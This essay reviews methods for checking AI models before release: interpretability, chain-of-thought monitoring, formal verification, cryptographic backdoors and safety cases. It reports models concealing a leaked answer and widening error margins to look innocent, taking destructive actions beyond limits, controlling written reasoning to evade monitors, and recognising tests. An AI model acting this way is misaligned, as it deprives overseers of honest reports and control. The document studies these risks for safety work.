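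In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) does not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. Interpretability methods make errors, and there is no ground truth to compare their results with. Proving that a model is not deceptive is especially hard, because researchers who find no deception may have looked in the wrong place or failed to recognise it. Nanda doesn't recommend relying on testing instead, since a sufficiently intelligent system could get around tests too. He still thinks interpretability is worth funding, and wants it to be one of several defences.

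In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of research into network mechanisms have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. They attribute this to the mistaken assumption that a network's behaviour breaks down into mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. They would rather start from large-scale patterns in a network's activity, as scientists do with other complex systems.

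This research has provided at least a small insight, since swapping "Texas" for "California" inside the model made it answer "Sacramento." The objection about complexity is stronger, and Lindsey and colleagues partly concede it. They conclude that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. Better tools might shrink the graph or read it automatically, but a person would then have to rely on the tool's summary.

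By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had given up trying to understand models completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explains that it would instead judge its methods by how well they did on measurable tasks related to safety. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Developers can already use probes as an extra warning sign, but nobody in this dispute thinks that present methods can guarantee the absence of deception. The disagreement is mainly about whether any future method could.

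### Internal evidence before release in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one of the most extensive uses of these methods before a release. The company listed worrying concepts, such as deception and reward hacking, and found the matching features in a sparse autoencoder. It then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Another AI model sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

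In one case, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. While it did this, a feature that Anthropic labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The label is the researchers' summary of the text that activates the feature, and doesn't show that the model felt anything. The finding was still useful because rewarding the model for an action it represents as wrong might teach it to ignore other restrictions.

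In a more serious case, an early version of the model was told not to read certain records because they contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer anyway. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing the leak and widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features linked to cheating became active once the answer appeared. This suggests that the model found the answer by accident but concealed the leak deliberately. Its written reasoning also revealed this, so the internal readings mainly confirmed what a careful reader would have suspected.

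Anthropic's experiments also give reason for caution about using features to control a model. When the company strengthened a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" while the model was searching for passwords and other credentials, the model searched less because it refused more often. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, apparently because the idea of looking for credentials no longer came up. Someone who knew only the label would probably have predicted only one of these results.

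A newer tool, described in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, produces sentences instead of features. One model describes a set of activations in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activations closely match the originals. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that these descriptions indicated Claude thought it was being tested in 26% of problems on a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of conversations with real users. The descriptions can include invented details, because training rewards text that helps to rebuild the activations, whether or not every detail is true. Anthropic acknowledges this, and gives more weight to a concept that appears repeatedly.

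Anthropic used some of these findings to correct problems in training, but it did not use them to decide who could use the model. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's hacking ability. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its assessment of a successor, Claude Mythos 5, that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal evidence indicated it was aware of crossing a line. The company still released the model, after finding its behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier one. OpenAI had less internal evidence to draw on when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, the company was only starting to invest in methods other than reading the model's chain of thought.

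### Written reasoning as a partial window

A model's chain of thought is easier to read than its activations. On a hard problem, the model writes down intermediate results and uses them in later steps, so the text is part of the computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several rival companies, calls such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity".

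The text may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't work out that cosine directly. When the researchers mentioned that someone had got 4 by hand, the model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, with 0.8 as the cosine. The attribution graph revealed that it had started from the suggested answer and divided by 5:

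4 / 5 = 0.8

Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8, which confirmed that it had used those steps. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. Someone reading only the text could not have told the real calculation from the invented one. The researchers detected the invented one partly because they had a good idea of what they would find.

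OpenAI's tests in 2026 support Pachocki's warning that the company can rely on written reasoning less and less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. Astra also appeared to behave better, receiving about half as many flags for serious misconduct as the previous model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, describes this as a seesaw in which models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. However, a drop in flags is less reassuring when the monitor depends partly on text that the model is learning to control. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text, and most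 of its evidence of evasion came from tests in which it told the model to evade detection.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better can do more unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over the text. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but together they suggest that monitoring will get harder as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction allows more unwritten reasoning. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of a language model's loss, so developers lower it when they train a model to reduce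 that loss, and this weakens chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard.

Independent testing supports this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the relevant properties in UK AISI's tests of models before release. It found that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it warned about the problem in May.

### The completeness problem

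Even a correct explanation of part of a network places no limit on what the rest can do. Researchers often summarise how much they have explained as a share of the variance in a model's activity, but a dangerous mechanism may account for almost none of it. Suppose one is active on a single word in a million, and its effect on the activations is ten times the typical size. Variance depends on the square of the size, so the mechanism's share is about

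10² / 1,000,000 = 0.0001

or 0.01%. An explanation that captured 99.99% of the variance could leave it out entirely. The share also depends on the text that the researchers used to measure it. A mechanism that none of that text activated would contribute nothing, and the explanation could score 100% without including it.

Researchers also cannot assume that the mechanism they have found is the only one behind a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the answer in almost every prompt they studied. When the model with the planted objective recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, the recommendation came mostly from a separate habit of suggesting chocolate in any recipe, and the features for the reward models' quirks played only a small part. A developer who removed only the planted objective could have left that habit in place.

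Inspecting a model's internals can reveal a failure that no test has triggered, but it can't yet show that no failures remain. That would require proving a claim about everything the network does across a whole set of inputs, including what is done by parts of the network nobody has interpreted. Researchers in formal verification try to prove claims of this kind.

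## What can be proved about a neural network before release?

A test checks one input at a time, but a proof can cover every input in a defined set, even an infinite one. In formal verification, someone states a property precisely, such as "for every input in this range, the output stays below 10", and a program tries to prove it or find an input that violates it. The program treats the network as a long formula, so it can succeed without anyone knowing what the network's parts represent.

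### How a proof covers every input

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so its output is max(0, *x*). This tiny network has one input and two ReLUs:

*y* = max(0, *x* − 1) + max(0, 3 − *x*)

Suppose a developer wants to be sure that *y* never exceeds 3 when *x* is between 0 and 4. A tester who tried a million values of *x* would still have to guess about the rest. But each ReLU is either on or off, which leaves only four cases:

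| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Values of *x* | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 0 to 1 | 3 − *x*, so between 2 and 3 |
| On | On | 1 to 3 | Always 2 |
| On | Off | 3 to 4 | *x* − 1, so between 2 and 3 |
| Off | Off | None | Impossible |

The four cases together prove the property for every value in the range. The same approach works in principle for larger networks, but each extra ReLU doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

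*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to skip most of the cases. The program looks for an input that violates the property, using an extended version of the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily lets ReLUs have incorrect outputs and corrects them one at a time. It considers a ReLU's on and off cases separately only if it has to correct that ReLU repeatedly. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs this way was often enough to settle the rest. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property, so the program has proved it.

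Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs were the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. It could advise "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a fault between the tested points.

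| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, in a specified range of situations, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the one network checked |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in the time allowed |
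| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | False: Reluplex found a counterexample |

The counterexample confirmed a fault also seen in simulations, and the developers could retrain the network to remove it. Some proofs were slow. Proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

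### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running it through the network, but nobody knows an efficient way to find a counterexample whenever one exists.

To show that finding one can be hard, the researchers turned a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle gives a list of statements such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether all of them can be true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a statement with parts *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃:

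result = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

Each statement's result is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 otherwise. The results of *n* statements can add up to *n* only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The argument that verification must take exponential time in the worst case, with each increase in the size of the network multiplying the time, has lost its usual support. It assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes as the claim that the worst-case time for such logic puzzles is exponential. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

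The new algorithm does not give engineers a faster verifier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its better version is an exhaustive search for any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation also does not establish that P equals NP. Whether every NP-complete problem has an efficient solution remains open.

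### How large a network can be

Worst-case results say little about how long a typical network takes, and verifiers have improved enormously since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the best tools:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation | All 186 questions settled: 139 properties hold, 47 fail |
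| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes leave the label alone | All 18 properties hold |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence all get the right label | All 1,080 questions settled: 418 properties hold, 662 fail |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu question within the limit of 116 seconds per question. VGG16 has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the proofs about it cover only small changes to 18 chosen photographs.

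Language models are much further beyond current proof methods than the size of VGG16 suggests. They are transformers, a more complicated type of network, and the competition's benchmark for image transformers used models with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The text classifiers worked from lists of 30 numbers, which a separate language model had produced from each sentence, and the proofs did not cover that model.

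The accuracy that can be proved for image classifiers under attack is also much lower than the accuracy measured against known attacks. One classifier in the competition correctly classifies 57.19% of ordinary CIFAR10 photographs. A verifier can prove that it classifies 35.49% of photographs correctly no matter how an attacker changes each pixel by up to 3% of its range. The most robust classifier in Bunzel's review scored 75.28% against known attacks of that size. Some of the difference may be real robustness that nobody can yet prove, but no new attack of that size could lower the 35.49%.

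This assumes that the verifier is correct, but verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a proof can be wrong about a borderline case. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that other software can check.

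### Randomised smoothing

Developers can also change a classifier to make it easier to prove something about. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a method that works with any classifier, however large:

1. Add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Have the classifier label the noisy copy.
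3. Repeat this many times and take the most common label as the answer.

Let *p*A be the probability of the most common label and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The answer is then the same for every altered photograph within a distance

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The distance between two photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their pixel values. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. If σ is 0.5, *p*A is 0.99 and *p*B is 0.01, the two points are about 2.33 and −2.33, so

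*R* = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16

This guarantee includes changes that an attacker chooses, whereas the statistical certificate that Levy and Perl propose concerns random changes. It still depends on sampling, because nobody knows the exact probabilities. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three limits the chance of any other label to 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That gives a radius of about 1.72, which a million copies would raise only to about 2.26.

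A radius of 1.16 covers very little. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one value from 0 to 1 stays within the radius, but changing two values that much gives a distance of √2, or about 1.41. A small sticker that changed 300 values by 0.5 each would be at a distance of about 8.7. Tilting the camera slightly can also change thousands of values. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was correct, with a guaranteed radius of 0.5, on 49% of ImageNet photographs in their experiments.

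The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and every new photograph needs its own calculation. The guarantee also doesn't show that the label is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure on adversarial images. There, the radius measures how far an attacker can alter the image while the classifier keeps giving the same wrong answer.

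### The specification problem

Researchers often choose to prove robustness because they can do so without defining the right answer. They can require that small changes to an image not affect its label, even though nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels show a cow. The ACAS Xu engineers could try to prove more because their inputs were physical quantities such as distance and speed.

Even Katz and colleagues made one of their properties too strict. It required that, when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score of the five options. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks and proved the property for only one. The researchers later decided that the violations were acceptable, because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice.

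Nobody can define "causes no harm" as a property of a language model's inputs and outputs, because both are text, and whether a text causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. The same question and answer about the lethal dose of a painkiller could help a nurse prevent a death or help someone cause one.

Developers can state narrower properties, for example that the model never produces any phrase on a banned list. Even if someone proved this for a large model, the model could still give dangerous instructions in different words. A developer could instead define harm as whatever a second AI model scores above some threshold. That definition is precise enough for a proof, but the proof would be only as good as the second model's judgement.

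### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes defining safety by what an AI system does to the world. This approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

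Suppose a network controls the gates of a dam that overflows when the water reaches 100 metres. In the world model, rain raises the level by at most 5 metres a day and fully open gates lower it by 6. The specification is that the dam never overflows. A verifier proves that the network opens the gates fully whenever the level is above 94 metres. Water at or below 94 metres can rise to at most 99 by the next day, and water above 94 falls by at least 1 metre a day. So if the level starts at or below 99 metres, it can never reach 100.

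Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems at least as safety-critical as today's infrastructure should meet standards at least as strict. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety guarantees, and that research could plausibly make this feasible while keeping the resulting systems competitive.

Some supporters hope to avoid verifying large networks. A talk called *Provably Safe AI* describes a program that analyzes a network trained to add numbers, identifies the algorithm it has learned and writes that algorithm in Python. A verifier can then prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. The speaker acknowledges that this is a toy example. It works because addition has a short algorithm, and nobody knows of a short program that does what a large language model does.

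Critics mostly object to the world model. If a fallen tree blocks the dam's gates, or a storm raises the water by 8 metres in a day, the dam can overflow even if the proof is correct. Engineers can study a dam well enough to make this unlikely. But physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a verifier could use, and even with such rules, someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for the proof to apply. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a speaker compares what some proposals ask for to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker supports using AI to build formally verified software, but doesn't think this can replace work on AI safety, and thinks a world with only such tools would be uncompetitive.

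These objections are strong against a guarantee for a general-purpose assistant, whose actions could affect almost anything, but weaker against one for a system with a narrow task and few ways to affect the world. Chip designers already work with partial guarantees, proving properties of small components and testing the whole design with random inputs. Supporters of such guarantees accept that the slow spread of formal methods is evidence that they are difficult. They reply that AI will make guarantees more necessary by making attackers more powerful, and could make them easier to produce as systems become better at mathematics.

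### What machine-written proofs change

Events in 2026 strengthened the second part of that reply. AI systems now write long proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In September, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. Scientific American wrote that the proof's certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

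AI has also made verifiers easier to build. Two people using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, 56 fewer than the winner. Making proofs easier to produce could also help developers check the verifiers themselves and the ordinary software around a model.

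It is less clear how much this will help with large networks. Mathematicians can often prove a theorem about infinitely many numbers with one general argument, but a property of a trained network may hold only because of the particular values of billions of parameters. In that case, even the shortest proof could be enormous. False properties cannot be proved at all, and 662 of the 1,080 properties of the text classifiers were false.

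People still have to decide what to prove. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* warns that having Lean proofs for ten results does not mean that every proof establishes the claimed result. Szeider checked the Lean statement of OpenAI's result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. Experts can find such differences by comparing the Lean statement with a conjecture they already know, but they have no agreed mathematical statement of "causes no harm" to use for such a comparison.

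A proof also cannot show that a mathematical model matches the world. The Navier–Stokes theorem is true of the equations but not of water, because real fluids never reach infinite speed. If a safety proof relied on those equations in conditions where they break down, its conclusion could be wrong even if Lean confirmed every step.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Proofs can also establish what inspectors cannot do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier a customer pays them to train. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature, which an attacker could hide in tiny changes to the input. If the model finds one, it gives the answer the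 attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves as before.

Testers without the key have practically no chance of producing a valid signature, so they will not see the backdoor work, however many inputs they have time to try. An exact verifier such as Reluplex could in principle find an input that triggers it, but this would amount to forging a signature, which would take an impossibly long time.

Someone who could read this model's parameters might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor for some simpler learning methods, which fit a model to randomly generated features of the data. No efficient test can detect this backdoor, even with full access to the parameters and training data. The trainer plants it by tampering only with the random numbers, while using the agreed algorithm and data.

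These results depend on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can forge signatures efficiently. If P equalled NP, forgery would be efficient and the signature method would fail. But if the assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can find every backdoor in every network.

The results do not show that ordinary models contain such flaws, because someone has to plant the backdoor on purpose. There is no apparent reason why ordinary training would produce a fault hidden behind a secret key. Auditors with access to a language model's parameters and training data have found a hidden aim that researchers had planted without cryptography. The backdoor that survives full inspection applies only to particular learning methods, which do not include those used for large language models. The danger is greatest for customers who cannot supervise the training. Even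 a customer who approved the data and the code would need evidence that the trainer chose the random numbers honestly.

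## How is evidence combined into a decision to release?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have test scores, records of staff use, readings of the model's internals and a few proofs about small components. None of these is enough to decide on its own. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

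### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "releasing this model does not create an unacceptable risk". The developer breaks this claim into subclaims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each. The developer also lists what safety engineers call defeaters, which are reasons a subclaim might be false despite the evidence.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the case must state the conditions it covers, and that reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems. In their sketch for a language model, the developer claims that the model has a less than one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools,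 after which the developer needs a new case.

A developer might argue in three ways that a model will not help anyone make a biological weapon:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability to help | Specialists test it on the hardest steps | It may underperform on purpose |
| Safeguards stop it from helping | Red teams fail to get past the filters | Someone may invent a new jailbreak |
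| The model refuses even without safeguards | Auditors remove the filters and find no harmful answers | It may recognise the audit and behave differently elsewhere |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments. If any one of them is sound, the model will not provide the help. But each depends on several claims all being true. The inability argument, for example, might require that the tests cover every step that matters and measure real skill, that the model performed as well as it could, that new tools will not make it much more capable, and that nobody can retrain it to help.

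### How confidence compounds

Suppose the developer is 90% confident in each of those five claims. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. If the developer doesn't know how the claims are related, it can be sure only of

1 − (5 × 0.1) = 0.50

If five claims are each held with 90% confidence, confidence that all five are true can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 50% if each claim is false in a different tenth of the possible situations, and 90% if the claims can only fail together.

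Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to a small part of a safety case about hacking. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence in all of them together required about 99.3% confidence in each. They doubted that anyone could reach this level for claims about uncertain future events, and expected the problem to be worse for a complete case. With 100 necessary claims, the second calculation would require 99.95% confidence in each.

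Alternative arguments have the opposite effect. If a developer is 70% confident in each row of the table, and the rows are independent, the chance that at least one argument is sound is

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97

If a single flaw would defeat all three arguments, the chance is still 70%. A model that recognises tests could defeat both the first and third arguments by hiding its ability in one set of tests and its willingness in another.

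The percentages are judgements. To make them less dependent on one person's opinion, Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts. Others can repeat this procedure, which is an advantage over asking the developer's staff, but similar models may all make the same mistake.

A further complication is that confidence in an argument is separate from the risk that the argument is about. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is one in 10 million. If the argument is wrong, the developer would put the risk at one in 1,000. The overall risk is then

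0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

or about one in 20,000, which is 500 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

### Missing branches

These calculations cover only the claims that someone has written down. Suppose a developer argues in a safety case that a model is safe because it can't build weapons, break into computers or deceive its supervisors. But the model also gives dangerously wrong drug doses whenever a hospital's software records weight in a certain format, and nobody has noticed. Because the safety case doesn't cover this unknown failure mode, the developer could be certain of every supporting claim and still be wrong that the model is safe.

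One could add a claim that the list of dangers is complete. If the developer is 80% sure of it, and 99% sure of each of five other independent claims, its overall confidence is

0.8 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.76

With completeness at 80%, raising the other five claims to 99.9% each brings the total to just under 0.80, and further work on those five cannot raise it above 0.80. Their scores also don't help the developer decide whether completeness should be 80% or 30%. That decision requires different evidence, such as how many new dangers an outside team finds when it starts from scratch.

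Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, shows how a safety case can omit a branch of its argument. It argues that a model covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend would need both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

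*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both were accidents that ordinary controls failed to stop. A model with permission to change important software might do similar damage with one change that a reviewer accepts, even if it scores badly on tests of stealth.

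The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital cases undermine DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Nobody in either case was trying to cause harm, so the cases do not show how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

The reviewers also judged that the test evidence moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. DeepMind gave no overall level of confidence. However, it published the case voluntarily, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research.

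### How aviation reaches one in a billion

Aircraft engineers also cannot test for the failures they fear most, since the usual target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take far too long to confirm. They rely on knowing how the parts fit together. Suppose an aircraft can fly with either of two hydraulic pumps, and each pump fails about once in 50,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

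1/50,000 × 1/50,000 = 1 in 2.5 billion

Understanding the design makes an otherwise impossible test practical. By the rule of three, it takes about 150,000 hours without a failure to support the figure for one type of pump, and 100 pumps on test benches could run that many hours between them in about nine weeks.

The calculation fails if both pumps draw power from the same cable. Engineers can check for that on a wiring diagram and add a second cable. Language model developers have nothing comparable, and two safeguards that look separate may depend on the same internal feature of the model.

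Independent copies help less with software because they tend to share faults, as Butler and Finelli found. Barrett and colleagues point to DO-178C, a standard that ties the amount of assurance work on aircraft software to how serious a failure would be. A manufacturer can support a claim about risk indirectly by showing that it followed the standard. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI in 2025, so developers had to decide for themselves how much work was enough.

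### The dispute over borrowing the method

Buhl and colleagues support safety cases for AI mainly because writing out the argument that a system is safe exposes the argument's weak points. Most leading developers already have safety policies that set capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards above them. A company could follow its policy and still be wrong about where the danger starts. In a safety case, it would have to explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough. Safety cases also let developers use whatever methods suit a new model, which fixed rules might not allow.

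They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to provide reliable assurance for much more dangerous future systems, and that few people are qualified to review the arguments. Even in older industries, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

Feakins and colleagues accept the goal but argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument that it is safe. AI developers mostly start a safety case once the model exists, and then argue that the model is safe because they could not find a problem. If they leave out most of what made safety cases work in other industries, they cannot cite the success of those safety cases as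 a reason to use their own.

Some safety cases count only disasters that cost billions of dollars or thousands of lives. Feakins and colleagues also object to this way of choosing dangers, and ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard only when it could do that much damage. A narrow definition leaves out harms such as sycophancy, and may leave out early signs of something worse. Finally, they warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that people fill in to approve a decision they have already made.

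The criticism about timing is partly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that some industries start the safety case before they build the system and update it throughout its life. Their main example was deployment, but they said safety cases could also inform decisions about training. A defender could add that early design choices are less useful in AI. An engineer who thickens a turbine blade knows roughly what the change will do, but a developer who changes the training data may cause side effects that no theory predicts. That is a good reason not to expect aviation's level of confidence, but it doesn't excuse a developer from recording what it tried during training and what went wrong.

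The objection about paper safety is harder to answer, and AI may make the problem worse. Some of DeepMind's reviewers point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Now that language models can write coherent documents, an executive may approve a case that nobody in the company fully understands. The reviewers propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it, challenge it and revise it, and that they list what they do not understand. The team has devised questions for this purpose but has not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

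Feakins and colleagues describe a British standard under which the person responsible for a risk must reduce it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The standard sets no single acceptable level of risk. It suits known dangers, since a company can estimate what another month of red teaming would cost and how many jailbreaks it would probably find. It gives little guidance about unidentified failures, because nobody can say how much a given safeguard reduces them.

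### What developers claim in late 2026

In its September 2026 guidelines for frontier training, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. They apply while the model is still in training, which addresses part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism.

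OpenAI's standard for release also depends on judgement. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company releases a model with highly dangerous abilities only when it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who also run the business that profits from the release, accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

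Alongside the staged reviews it described in November, OpenAI contains models during research and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection. Monitors automatically stop the job if they detect that a model has got online, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. These measures can limit the damage even from unpredicted failures, if the failures are noticed in time.

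Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". OpenAI promised to disclose straightforward incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, though complex cases may take longer. Prompt disclosure can help other developers add missing branches to their own safety cases.

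Anthropic publishes risk reports about whether its models might sabotage the company's work or oversight. Its 2025 pilot report described the risk as very low but not completely negligible. This wording leaves room for the unexpected but gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether "very low" means one in 1,000 or one in a million. The difference would matter a great deal for a model that millions of people use. METR reviewed the pilot report and, in March 2026, a later report on Claude Opus 4.6.

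### What outside auditors can establish

Outside reviewers can test a developer's argument without having a stake in the release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell the public how far to rely on an audit:

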